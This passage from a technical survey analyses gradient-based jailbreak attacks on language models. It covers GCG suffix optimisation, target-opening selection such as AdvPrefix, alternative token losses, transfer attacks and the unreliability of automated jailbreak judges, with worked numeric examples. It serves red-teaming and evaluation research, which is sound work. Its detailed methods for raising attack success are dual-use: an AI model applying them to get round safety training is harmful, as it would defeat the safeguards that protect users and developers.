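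Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of responses flagged by the judge that are real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge flags. The measured success rate equals the true rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured both on 596 responses that people had labelled. A purpose-built classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it would overstate the number of successes in that set by about 17%. Three general-purpose models acting as judges had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but recalls between 0.06 and 0.65. The one with the lowest recall would report about 7% of the true number of successes. These ratios don't carry over to other experiments, because precision falls when real successes are rarer.

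*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results on the outputs of actual attacks. The study collected 6,642 human labels for responses from four open models under five kinds of attack, including GCG, and compared them with the verdicts of four judges. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many of the judges did little better than guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where guessing would give 50%. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they were almost unanimously wrong.

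The human labellers saw only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded nearly all the plain refusals. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to doubtful cases, and accuracy would be much higher on a full set of responses. But determining whether a low-loss attack has worked depends on judging these doubtful cases correctly.

The same study tracked attacks during the search and found no clear rise in human-rated harmfulness from early steps to late ones. This is further evidence that continued optimisation may not improve the answer. But the same filter limits this evidence, because the labels measure how harmful the flagged responses were, not whether the search produced more of them.

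*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects a reported success rate for false alarms by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this moved the Best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N sends thousands of randomly altered copies of a request and counts a success if the judge flags any of the responses, so the judge has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. If the judge also misses many real successes, the rate would need a second adjustment.

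### One response or many

The number of responses per prompt also affects the result. Testers usually generate one response to a GCG suffix with greedy decoding, which gives a pass or fail instead of a probability. In the "The sky is green" example, suffix A fails this test and suffix B may pass. If the tester samples 100 responses instead, the target appears at least once 82% of the time with A and 78% of the time with B.

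Exposure bias therefore depends partly on how the tester generates the response. Sampling doesn't help in the same way when the model nearly always goes wrong after the target.

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured how much a single greedy response can miss. They sampled many responses from four open models to the prompts produced at every step of five attack methods, including GCG. For the same amount of computation, sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. GCG had spent less than 0.01% of its computation on generating a response, which left plenty to reallocate to sampling. They also found that many common optimisation strategies had little effect on how harmful the outputs were, and that harmful responses could appear with reasonable probability early in the search. Much of the gain therefore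 came from sampling more responses, because further optimisation barely changed their distribution.

An evaluation that samples many responses is more exposed to judge error. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 failed responses is 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses to a request before treating the attack as a success.

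A low success rate on single responses can also hide very different risks. Imagine two models that each comply 1% of the time on average. One complies with probability 1% on every request. The other always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the rest. After 100 samples per request, an attacker has succeeded on 63% of requests with the first model and on 1% with the second. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this difference from a small number of samples. They assume that the success probabilities of individual requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\theta$ is the success probability of a request, the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once in $N$ samples is

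$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)^N\big] = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha, \beta + N)}{B(\alpha, \beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. For large $N$, the share of requests that still hold out shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have a success probability close to zero, so extra samples help the attacker slowly. The token-forcing loss of a suffix on one request carries no information about this spread.

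### Why better optimisers still succeed more often

Ben-Tov and Sharif report a result that seems to contradict the idea that loss is a poor guide to success. Among the 14 search methods they ranked, those that reached lower losses also tended to produce more successful attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

The two findings are compatible because they compare different things. Suppose a model completes the request in 10% of the runs where it writes the target, and never otherwise. If five optimisers get it to write the target in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of their runs, their success rates will be 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. Across the optimisers, the rank correlation between producing the target and succeeding is 1, yet the best optimiser fails 91% of the time. Among runs that produce the target, the success rate is 10% whatever the exact loss.

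Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison resembles the one between the five optimisers. It covers methods of very different strength and averages each over 180 runs, so chance differences between suffixes mostly cancel out. It also left room for a lower loss to make a difference. In a separate check with a similar set-up, their version of GCG reached an average final loss of about 0.6 on Gemma-3-12B. Whether that is a sum or a mean, the target is still far from certain at that loss, so a better optimiser could make it appear more often. Zhu and colleagues' low-loss and prefilled attacks left less room for improvement, because the target opening was already in place or nearly so.

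Other differences may have strengthened the correlation. Ben-Tov and Sharif used newer models and varied target texts, so a compliant opening may have led to a compliant answer more often than in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. They also scored success with StrongREJECT, which would have raised the correlation if lower losses turned refusals into unfaithful answers and StrongREJECT counted some of those as successes. Such errors probably don't explain the whole correlation, since Zhu and colleagues found StrongREJECT the most accurate of the three existing judges. Separating these effects would require human labels for many runs of one optimiser on one model, and a separate analysis of the runs that produced the target.

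A tester can reasonably use the loss to compare two optimisers or to tell that a search has hardly begun to work. Once several suffixes all produce the target, the loss is a poor way to choose among them, and the tester learns more by generating and reading full responses to each.

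## How much does the choice of target text matter?

Two target texts that mean almost the same thing can differ enormously in how hard they are to reach. Thompson and Sklar gave Llama-3-8B a request that it refuses, with no suffix, and found that it would begin its response with "Here" with probability $4 \times 10^{-6}$ and with "Sure" with probability $8 \times 10^{-15}$. For this model, the first word of "Here is a limerick" was therefore 500 million times as likely as the first word of "Sure, here is a limerick".

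These probabilities correspond to losses of 12.4 for "Here" and 32.5 for "Sure". Reducing the loss by 0.69 doubles the probability, so the probability of "Here" must double about 17 times to reach one half, and that of "Sure" about 46 times. GCG replaces one token per step, and a replacement usually lowers the loss only a little. If each step lowered it by 0.1 on average, the difference of 20 would take 200 extra steps to close. The extra steps are due to the higher starting loss rather than a weaker gradient, since the derivative of $-\log p$ with respect to the model's raw score for a word is $p - 1$, which is almost exactly $-1$ for both words.

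Thompson and Sklar expected the extra effort but didn't measure it, and their figures come from one request. But other researchers have had the same difficulty, and the better wording depends on the model. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used "Sure, here" as the standard opening for Llama-2 but switched to "Here is" for Llama-3 to make the search easier.

A target that is easier to elicit doesn't necessarily make an attack more successful. When Zhu and colleagues reran GCG on Llama-3 with the target "Here is" instead of "Sure, here is", the final losses fell, but the success rate stayed the same or rose only slightly. The new wording made the opening easier to produce but did little to improve the rest of the response.

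### Two criteria for an opening

AdvPrefix, a method from Zhu and colleagues, selects a target for each combination of model and request. It favours openings that are fairly likely before the search begins, because the search may never find a prompt that produces an unlikely one. It also favours openings that the model usually follows with a full answer, because a model can write a promise to answer and then stop or change the subject.

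AdvPrefix gets its candidate target texts from models that other developers have fine-tuned to rarely refuse. It has such a model answer the request several times, steering the wording towards text to which the tested model assigns high probability. It then takes openings of different lengths from the answers and discards duplicates and refusals.

Measuring the starting loss of each candidate takes one run of the tested model. Measuring how well the model continues from a candidate is harder, because the continuation depends on the final suffix, which doesn't exist yet. AdvPrefix uses a simple handwritten prompt in place of the suffix, prefills the candidate, samples 25 continuations and has a judge score them. Across four models and 50 requests, success rates measured this way correlated with those of the finished attacks.

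The method then combines the two measurements. If $x_0$ is the starting prompt and $a(t)$ is the share of prefilled continuations that succeed, it looks for a target with a low value of

$$-\log p(t \mid x_0) \;-\; w \log a(t)$$

With $w = 1$, this would be the negative logarithm of the product $p(t \mid x_s) \times P(\text{success} \mid t, x_s)$ from the earlier inequality, estimated before the search. Zhu and colleagues set $w$ to 20, which puts far more weight on the continuation. The higher weight makes sense because the search will lower the first term but does not directly affect the second. They add that a stronger search method justifies a higher weight.

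Suppose there are two candidate targets for the library assistant. "Here is a limerick" has a starting loss of 10 and leads to a real limerick 20% of the time. A longer opening that includes the limerick's first line has a starting loss of 25 and leads to a real limerick 80% of the time. With $w = 1$, the short opening has the better (lower) score, 11.6 compared with 25.2. With $w = 20$, the long one does, 29.5 compared with 42.2. At that weight, making a real limerick four times as likely offsets about 28 units of starting loss, which is more than the gap between "Here" and "Sure".

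### What the selected targets changed

According to the published abstract, replacing GCG's default targets raised the success rate on Llama-3 from 14% to 80%. In that experiment, GCG generated the entire 40-token prompt, and the tester didn't include the request. In the more common setting, where GCG adds a suffix to the request, the rate rose from 16% to 70% with 40 tokens and from 13% to 55% with 20 tokens. In each comparison, only the target changed.

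The table gives results for all four models with a 40-token suffix and a single target per request. Each cell shows the percentage with the default target, then the percentage with the selected target.

| Model | Success | Direct refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 26.1 → 38.6 | 49.7 → 53.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 24.1 → 7.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | 16.4 → 69.7 | 37.3 → 12.1 | 21.8 → 3.0 | 24.5 → 15.2 |
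| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.5 → 53.5 | 48.8 → 13.1 | 17.3 → 3.0 | 17.3 → 30.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 9.5 → 51.0 | 5.3 → 10.4 | 11.6 → 5.2 | 73.7 → 33.3 |

The gains have different causes on different models. On Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, direct refusals fell by about two thirds or more, as one would expect if the new openings were easier to elicit. Unfaithful answers became more common on Llama-3.1, probably because many attacks that would have ended in a refusal now produced these answers instead. On Llama-2 and Gemma-2, refusals rose slightly, which suggests that the new openings were, if anything, harder to elicit. The whole gain on those two models came from better continuations.

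The improvement also occurs without GCG. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with AutoDAN, which builds prompts from more natural-looking text, the success rate rose from 5% to 78% on Llama-3, but only from 51% to 60% on Llama-3.1. Across all their single-target comparisons, the gain ranged from about 9 to 73 percentage points, so the headline result for Llama-3 is near the top of the range.

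The design has a weakness: the same automatic judge helped choose the targets and then scored the attacks. A target could therefore win because it led to answers that this judge overrated. Zhu and colleagues checked the whole-prompt results with three other judges. On Llama-3, the default target scored between 14.5% and 38% and the selected target between 82% and 84%, so the size of the gain depends on the judge, but it is large under all three.

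Selecting targets also takes a lot of compute, because each candidate needs many sampled continuations, but a tester can reuse the chosen targets in later attacks. Selection requires a model that will answer the request, or another source of realistic openings.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety training doesn't generalise well to new openings. They suspect that developers trained the newer models to recover from compliant openings. If so, the developers had to create those openings themselves, and a model trained mostly on standard ones may have learned to recover from "Sure, here is" but not from an opening that wasn't in its training data.

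### How long should the target be?

Longer candidates tended to have higher success rates after prefilling and also higher starting losses, so AdvPrefix's two criteria often conflict. The general trade-off follows from the rules of probability. Let $t$ be an opening and $t'$ a longer opening that begins with $t$. Every successful answer that starts with $t'$ also starts with $t$, and therefore

$$p(t' \mid x_s)\, P(\text{success} \mid t', x_s) \;\le\; p(t \mid x_s)\, P(\text{success} \mid t, x_s)$$

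For a fixed suffix, a longer target can only weaken the guarantee. A longer target helps through the search for a suffix, which makes the target more likely but largely leaves the text after it to the model.

For example, suppose that with the current suffix the assistant writes "Here is a limerick" with probability 0.6 and continues to a real limerick 10% of the time. It writes a longer opening, which includes the limerick's first line, with probability 0.05 and then finishes the limerick 90% of the time. The success rate is therefore at least 6% with the short target and at least 4.5% with the long one. If the search could make either target certain without affecting the continuations, these minimums would be 10% and 90%. But if the search could only raise the long target's probability to 0.1, its minimum would be 9%, and the short target, at 10%, would be the better choice. The best length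 therefore depends on how strong the search is and how long it runs.

Each extra token also fixes a detail of wording that may have nothing to do with compliance. Suppose a target has ten more tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.8 because it would sometimes choose a synonym or different punctuation. These tokens add 2.2 to the summed loss and cut the probability of the whole target by a factor of nine. When a search reduces this part of the loss, it only makes the model more likely to use the exact phrasing.

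### Accepting any of several targets

A tester can allow some variation in wording by using several targets for the same request. There are two natural ways to combine their losses, and they can lead the search in opposite directions. To accept any of the targets $t_1, \dots, t_K$, the tester adds the probabilities and then takes the logarithm:

$$L_{\text{any}}(s) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(t_k \mid x_s)$$

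To demand all of them, the tester takes the logarithms first and then adds:

$$L_{\text{all}}(s) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(t_k \mid x_s)$$

Suppose the library assistant has the targets "Here is a limerick" and "An otter who lived", and a search has found suffixes X and Y.

| Suffix | Probability of target 1 | Probability of target 2 | $L_{\text{any}}$ | $L_{\text{all}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.001 | 1.20 | 8.11 |
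| Y | 0.03 | 0.03 | 2.81 | 7.01 |

The search keeps suffix X with $L_{\text{any}}$ and suffix Y with $L_{\text{all}}$. A single answer begins with one of the two targets 30.1% of the time with X and 6% with Y, so X is the better suffix if either opening is acceptable.

$L_{\text{all}}$ goes wrong here because it is the negative logarithm of a product, which for two targets is the chance that two independent answers would begin with target 1 and target 2 respectively. No tester needs that to happen, since one answer can have only one opening. During the search, the gradient of $L_{\text{all}}$ gives every target's own loss gradient a weight of 1, while the gradient of $L_{\text{any}}$ weights each by its target's share of the total probability, which for X is 0.997 for target 1 and 0.003 for target 2. Doubling the probability of target 2 from 0.001 to 0.002 would lower $L_{\text{all}}$ by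 0.69 but $L_{\text{any}}$ by only 0.003, which is appropriate because the change helps so little.

$L_{\text{any}}$ has the same form as the real goal, but it replaces the set $S$ of all successful responses with a short list of openings. No target on the list may be the beginning of another, a rule that AdvPrefix enforces. If the list had both "Here is" and "Here is a limerick", the sum would count answers that start with the longer one twice and could exceed 1.

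Requiring all the targets is right when they belong to different requests. A tester who wants one suffix to work on requests for a limerick about otters and a limerick about badgers needs both attacks to succeed, so a high probability for one target doesn't make up for a low probability for the other. Zou and colleagues use this kind of objective when they total the loss over several requests.

The weighting in $L_{\text{any}}$ can also be a drawback because it puts most of the effort into whichever target is most likely at the start. The search may therefore settle on the easiest opening even if it leads to poor answers. AdvPrefix reduces this risk by starting from one reference target and adding only targets whose success rate after prefilling is at least as high as the reference's. It also packs the targets into a single run of the model, so checking four targets takes much less compute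 than four separate runs.

Using four targets instead of a single selected one substantially raised the success rate only on Llama-3.1, from 45% to 60% with a 20-token suffix and from 53.5% to 61% with a 40-token suffix. On the other three models, the difference was never more than about two percentage points and was sometimes negative. In these experiments, choosing a good target mattered much more than adding further good ones.

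### Stating the opening in the prompt

A target text that suits one model may not suit another, which is a problem for transfer attacks. Yang and colleagues argue that the usual loss adds two constraints that are irrelevant to whether an attack works, and that these bias the search towards prompts that work only on the model used to find them.

One requirement of token-forcing loss is that the answer follow a fixed pattern. If the library assistant begins its limerick with "An otter who lived", the attack has worked, but the loss on "Sure, here is a limerick" remains high and the search continues to optimize it. Yang and colleagues measure this constraint as the loss on the target minus the loss on the compliant answer the model actually gives. As a baseline, they computed the loss over the first ten tokens of Llama-3's own answers to harmless requests and got values between 0.04 and 0.24.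 With ordinary GCG, the loss on the target stayed well above that range even after the attack had succeeded.

The end of the target also requires a particular layout. When asked for numbered steps, Llama-3 and Gemma tend to write a bold label after a blank line, whereas Llama-2 tends to write a plain label after a single line break. A search that pushes Llama-3 towards the target's exact layout is therefore optimizing a formatting detail that another model may handle differently.

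Their method changes the objective in two ways. The prompt explicitly tells the model which opening to use, so that the target matches the model's natural answer. The loss covers only the first two tokens of that opening, so the rest can vary. They also place the optimised text before the request. When they placed it after the request, scoring two tokens wasn't enough to make the whole opening likely.

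Yang and colleagues searched for a single text on 20 requests, using either Llama-3-8B or Llama-2-7B as the source model. They then tested it on 200 requests and seven other models, with three runs per condition. The table shows average success rates when Llama-3 was the source model, including versions with only one of the two changes.

| Objective | On Llama-3 itself | Average on seven other models |
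|---|---|---|
| GCG with an adapted target | 31.5% | 18.4% |
| Loss on the first tokens only | 25.8% | 14.1% |
| Opening stated in the prompt only | 51.0% | 44.8% |
| Both changes | 85.2% | 50.3% |

Stating the opening accounts for most of the improvement in transfer. With Llama-2 as the source, it raised the transfer rate from 20.5% to 49.3%, and relaxing the tail as well raised it only to 49.9%. Relaxing the tail without stating the opening didn't help, as one would expect if the first two tokens alone contain too little information about the answer.

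The averages hide a large difference between target models. For prompts found on Llama-3, the average success rate over Qwen2, Yi-1.5, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 rose from about 30% to 77%. Over the three more resistant models, Llama-2, Gemma and a late-2023 version of GPT-4, it rose from about 3% to 15%. The relative gain is larger for the resistant models, but most attacks on them still failed.

The length of the scored target mattered mainly for these resistant models. When Yang and colleagues extended the loss from two tokens to the whole target, transfer from Llama-3 to Llama-2 fell from 21% to 2.5%, while transfer to Qwen2 stayed at about 87%. Success on Llama-3 itself fell from 85.2% to 71.8%, but the separate comparison in the table gives 51.0% for what appears to be the same condition. The 51.0% figure has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points over three runs, so the effect on Llama-3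 is uncertain.

Stating the target helps even though Thompson and Sklar found that prompts containing part of the target often led Llama-2 to promise an answer and then refuse. The stated opening differs in that it continues past the promise to the label of the first step, so a model that copies it has started the answer as well as announced it. Nobody has tested whether this explains the different results. The judge may also contribute, because Yang and colleagues used the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues found that this classifier, among other judges, counts too many incomplete and unfaithful answers as successes.

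All four versions in the table include optimised text, so the results don't show how often the weaker models would have complied if given only the stated opening. Telling a model to begin its answer in a certain way is a known method of getting round refusals, so some of the 77% may owe little to the search. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that strong models remain hard to attack by transfer and that a filter for improbable text can still detect the prompts.

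### Changing the target during the search

AdvPrefix picks its targets for the starting prompt, before the search begins. As the suffix changes, so do the probabilities of compliant openings, and a different opening may become easier to reach. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses a new target after every few steps.

In each round, their method samples at least 30 answers from the tested model to the request with the current suffix. A judge scores the answers for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and the absence of a refusal. The best answer that passes a minimum harmfulness score becomes the next target, and the search optimizes the suffix towards its first 20 tokens for up to ten steps before sampling again. If no answer qualifies, the method draws more samples, and if it still can't reach a good target, it lengthens the suffix.

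A handwritten target is a single guess about which successful responses are most likely. Resampling updates that guess as the suffix changes, but it brings back the original problem with sampling, because the tester has no compliant answers to choose from when the model nearly always refuses.

Xiu and colleagues sample at a temperature of 2, which halves the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. This replaces the ratio between any two probabilities with its square root. If a refusal word has almost all the probability and "Here" has $4 \times 10^{-6}$, the ratio of "Here" to the refusal word rises from 1 to 250,000 to 1 to 500. The higher temperature also makes nonsense more likely, so the judge has to reject incoherent text as well.

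The method reportedly succeeded every time on 100 requests and 40 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, after an average of 13.7 rounds. The hardest model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, took 65 rounds on average and up to 402. In a comparison on four models with a limit of 300 steps, the method succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases. The success rate of COLD-Attack, which optimises the suffix in a similar way but keeps its target fixed, ranged from 13% on Qwen2.5 to 89% on Mistral.

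These numbers don't isolate the effect of changing the target. The method also adjusts the suffix length, the number of samples and the optimiser's settings as it goes, and any of these could have contributed to the advantage over COLD-Attack.

The scoring is a more serious problem, because the method selects its targets on the same five qualities that decide whether an attack counts as a success. The final score weights harmfulness at 0.4 and the other four qualities at 0.15 each, and an answer succeeds if it reaches 0.6. A completely harmless answer with full marks for relevance, usefulness, coherence and not refusing would therefore pass with exactly 0.6. The attack could well produce such answers, because the suffixes for Llama-3-8B averaged only about three tokens and Xiu and colleagues describe them as fluent and meaningful. A short, meaningful phrase can turn a request into a milder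 one, which the model may then answer instead.

The 40-model test set no limit on rounds, which adds to the uncertainty. The method judges an answer after each round, so false successes accumulate, as they do with Best-of-N. If the judge wrongly passed 5% of failed answers and its errors were independent, 65 rounds would produce at least one false success 96% of the time. This matters less for the many models on which at least half the requests needed only one round, but those one-round results still depend on the judge's first verdict being correct. Human labels for a sample of the answers judged successful would resolve much of this uncertainty.

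The comparison also includes AdvPrefix, but the results conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, who introduced the method. On Llama-3, Xiu and colleagues measured 42% for GCG with its usual target and 25% for AdvPrefix, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured 13% and 55% with a suffix of the same length. The two groups used different judges and different requests, and Xiu and colleagues ran the search for 300 steps rather than 1,000. If AdvPrefix selected longer targets, as its heavy weight on the continuation encourages, 300 steps might often have been too few to reach them. Neither group tested this explanation, and it wouldn't account for GCG's much higher score with fewer steps, which points to a difference in the judges or the requests.

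## What changes when the target tokens are weighted differently?

Suffix A has a slightly lower token-forcing loss than suffix B, 4.07 compared with 4.20, but only B produces the target "The sky is green" under greedy decoding. This example assumes that with A some other word has a probability of 0.6 at the start of the answer, while with B the most likely alternative to each target word has a probability of 0.30. A tester can correct the ranking by keeping the same target and combining the token losses differently.

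Let $p_i$ be the probability of the $i$-th target token given the earlier ones, and $\ell_i = -\log p_i$ its loss. Any loss $L$ built from these terms has the gradient

$$\nabla L = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \, \nabla \ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_i}$$

so the weights $w_i$ determine which tokens the search works on. In the standard sum, every weight is 1. Researchers have tried counting the first token more heavily, ignoring tokens that are already likely (clamping), leaning towards the least likely token (mellowmax), and comparing each token with its strongest rival (the margin loss).

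| Loss | Score of A | Score of B | Share of the weight on A's first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sum | 4.07 | 4.20 | 25% |
| First token counted five times | 19.71 | 8.40 | 63% |
| Clamped at 60% | 5.44 | 4.20 | 100% |
| Mellowmax with parameter 1 | 2.59 | 1.05 | 94% |
| Margin loss with zero margin | 3.40 | 0 | 100% |

Each row has its own scale, so only the order within a row matters. The standard sum is the only one that prefers A.

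The standard loss is less evenly spread than the 25% in the first row makes it look. The derivative of $\ell_i$ with respect to the model's raw score for the target token is $p_i - 1$. With suffix A, this is −0.98 for "The" and −0.05 for each of the other words, so "The" already accounts for about 87% of the total size of these four derivatives. For a suffix like A, reweighting may not change GCG's shortlist of replacements very much, but it can make more difference when GCG compares the candidates' exact losses.

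### Extra weight on the first token

The simplest change is to multiply the first term by a constant $w$:

$$L = w\,\ell_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{m} \ell_i$$

A and B were nearly tied, so any $w$ above about 1.05 reverses their order. *AdvPrompter* (2024) uses a more general weighted cross-entropy and adds a term that favours readable prompts. Giving more weight to the first target tokens suits a model whose safety training is shallow.

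The drawback is that the tester has to decide in advance which tokens will be hard to force. In "The sky is green", the hardest word may well be the last one, because a model that has written "The sky is" will usually continue with "blue". Suppose a suffix C gives each of the first three words a probability of 0.95 and "green" a probability of 0.02, with "blue" at 0.6. Counting the first token five times gives C a score of 4.27, about half of B's 8.40. The search would therefore prefer C, even though greedy decoding with C produces "The sky is blue". Clamping, mellowmax and the margin loss all give C the same score as A, so they still prefer B.

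### Clamping

Thompson and Sklar put a floor under each token's loss:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max(\ell_i,\; -\log 0.6)$$

Clamping gives any token with a probability of 60% or more a fixed loss of 0.51 and a weight of zero. A token below 60% keeps its ordinary loss and a weight of 1. Only "The" has a weight of 1 with A, while all four words do with B. Thompson and Sklar describe clamping as a way to spend less effort on tokens that are already well solved.

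The clamped loss also lets the search give up some probability on tokens that are already above 60%. Suppose a replacement in suffix A raises the probability of "The" from 0.02 to 0.025 but lowers that of "sky" from 0.95 to 0.65. The standard loss rises by 0.16, so the change looks harmful. The clamped loss falls by 0.22, because "sky" is still above 60% and its drop adds nothing to the loss. Accepting the replacement is right for a tester who uses greedy decoding, as Thompson and Sklar do, because "sky" is still the most likely token at its position and "The" is a little closer to being the most likely at its own.

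Once every target token has reached the floor, greedy decoding writes the whole target, because a token with 60% probability is always the most likely one. Sampling may still rarely produce the target. If each of twenty tokens has a probability of exactly 0.6, the model writes the full target in about four of every 100,000 samples, and raising those probabilities further would not lower the clamped loss.

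Clamping can also be stricter than greedy decoding requires. B's words are already more likely than the alternatives, at 0.35 to 0.30, but the loss keeps pushing their probabilities towards 0.6. The advantage of clamping is that the tester needs to know only the probabilities of the target tokens.

### Mellowmax

Mellowmax has no threshold. It moves smoothly from the mean of the token losses to the largest of them, depending on a parameter $\omega$:

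$$L_\omega = \frac{1}{\omega} \log\left(\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{\omega \ell_i}\right), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\omega \ell_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} e^{\omega \ell_k}}$$

As $\omega$ approaches zero, $L_\omega$ approaches the mean token loss and the weights become equal. As $\omega$ grows, $L_\omega$ approaches the largest token loss and nearly all the weight goes to the least likely token.

With $\omega = 1$, each $e^{\ell_i}$ is $1/p_i$, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the harmonic mean of the probabilities. A single small value sharply lowers a harmonic mean. A's is 0.075, although three of its four probabilities are 0.95, and B's is 0.35. The weights are proportional to $1/p_i$, so "The" gets 94% of the total weight in A and the other words get 2% each, while all four words in B get equal weight.

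If a search minimized only the largest token loss, its objective would not improve until the worst token did. Suppose a replacement raises the probability of three of B's words from 0.35 to 0.9 and leaves the fourth at 0.35. The probability of the whole target rises from 1.5% to about 26%, but the largest token loss stays at 1.05. Mellowmax with $\omega = 1$ falls from 1.05 to 0.44, so it reflects the improvement while still giving the most weight to the remaining weak word.

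Confirm Labs, the group behind Thompson and Sklar's work, used mellowmax in the 2023 Trojan Detection Competition, where teams searched for prompts that break a model's safety training or trigger behaviour planted in the model. The group won one of the four tracks and afterwards ran a small test comparing mellowmax with the standard loss. It tried to force each of 80 target strings from four starting points, with 50 GCG iterations per run. Fewer than one run in eight succeeded with the standard loss, compared with more than one in five with mellowmax.

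Over 320 runs, that is fewer than 40 successes compared with more than 64. Chance would rarely produce such a gap if the runs were independent, but four runs on the same target are not fully independent. Confirm Labs pointed out a more serious problem, which is that the organisers had trained the model to resist GCG with the standard loss, so any unfamiliar objective might have done better. The task may also have been just hard enough for an improvement to look large. The group also recalled a clear benefit on Llama-2, which had not had the same training, but gave no figures.

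The test also ran for only 50 iterations, while GCG searches often run for 500 steps or more. Mellowmax reached some targets sooner, but the standard loss might have reached many of them later.

### The margin loss

The margin loss asks only whether the target token beats every other token. Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, took it from earlier work by Carlini and Wagner on fooling image classifiers. If $z_i(v)$ is the model's raw score for token $v$ at position $i$, and $\kappa$ is the margin by which the target token $t_i$ must win, the loss is

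$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left(0,\; \max_{v \neq t_i} z_i(v) - z_i(t_i) + \kappa\right)$$

The difference between two raw scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. With zero margin, the loss on A's first word is therefore $\log(0.6/0.02) = 3.40$, and the later words add nothing to the loss because each is already the most probable word at its position. The loss for B is zero because this is true of all its words.

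A loss of zero means that greedy decoding writes the whole target, except in the case of ties, which a tiny positive margin rules out. If the first target token has the highest score, the model writes it. The second token's score was computed with the first already in place, so it applies to the model's next step, and the same holds for each later token. The standard loss has no such cut-off between failure and success, since B succeeds with a higher loss than A.

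While a target token is less likely than its strongest rival, the margin loss's gradient raises the target's raw score and lowers that rival's by the same amount. The standard loss instead lowers all the rivals' scores in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a replacement splits the 0.6 probability of A's leading rival evenly between two words and leaves "The" at 0.02. The standard loss stays the same, but the margin loss falls from 3.40 to 2.71 because "The" now needs a lower probability to become the most likely token. This is progress for a tester who uses greedy decoding, but the model is no more likely to write "The" in a sampled answer.

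Sitawarin and colleagues say the margin loss works better because it avoids vanishing gradients, an explanation that comes from the work on images. It doesn't fit token forcing very well, because the standard loss has a small gradient only when the target token is already close to certain, and by then the margin loss with a small margin has no gradient at all. The margin loss more likely helps because it stops optimizing target tokens that are already the most likely by the required margin.

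The margin determines when the loss stops rewarding further gains on a token. Sitawarin and colleagues used 0.001 for open models and 1 for OpenAI's GPT models, whose answers to the same prompt varied from one call to the next. With a margin of 1, the target token must be about 2.7 times as likely as its strongest rival. This protects against small fluctuations, but a large margin can bring back the original problem. In the example, A's total falls below B's again once the margin exceeds about 1.34, because the four target tokens that only narrowly beat their rivals in B then count as shortfalls.

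The main evidence comes from GCG++, Sitawarin and colleagues' modified version of GCG. They ran it on 50 requests and counted how often each model produced the exact target string. After 500 steps, GCG++ had raised the success rate from GCG's 56% to 80% on Llama-2-7B, from 86% to 96% on Vicuna-7B and from 70% to 80% on OpenChat-3.5. After 1,000 steps, GCG++ reached 94% on Llama-2, while GCG stayed at 56%.

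GCG++ combines the margin loss with several other changes. The largest effect on Llama-2 came from adding a space token to the start of the target, because the model strongly tends to begin its response with one and the original GCG code left it out. This correction alone raised success from 56% to 76%. On Vicuna and OpenChat, which didn't need the correction, the gain of 10 percentage points, or five requests out of 50, came from both the margin loss and improvements in how the search samples and filters candidates.

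Another version of GCG++ used the standard loss and chose candidates at random instead of by gradient. It still reached 78% on Llama-2 after 1,000 steps, so more than half of the improvement over GCG doesn't depend on the margin loss. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's 2026 controlled comparison, neither the margin loss nor clamping beat the standard loss when the search used a single request.

### Penalising the first mismatch

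Under greedy decoding, once the model's most likely token differs from the target token, the later target probabilities are conditioned on text that the model won't write. A loss can account for this by giving less weight to the target tokens after that first mismatch.

Sitawarin and colleagues first used this idea to save money. Their black-box attack queried OpenAI's API, which returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Finding any other token's probability took two queries, one with that token's raw score raised. With targets averaging 18 tokens and 32 candidates per step, scoring every target token would have used up a budget of 25,000 queries in 21 steps.

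Sitawarin and colleagues stopped scoring a candidate as soon as the model's most likely token differed from the target token. At each step, they kept the candidates that matched the target for the most tokens and compared their losses over the matching part. They assigned all the others an infinite loss. This can discard the candidate with the lowest loss over the whole target, but they judged that saving queries mattered much more.

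Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, saved queries while still minimising the standard summed loss. Because this loss can only grow as more tokens are added, their search could abandon a new prompt once its running total exceeded the worst loss on a list of the best prompts so far. This cut the cost by about 30% without rejecting any prompt that would have made the list. Both teams' query methods relied on a feature that OpenAI changed in March 2024. Hayase and colleagues say that testers could still recover the probabilities after the change, but at a much higher cost.

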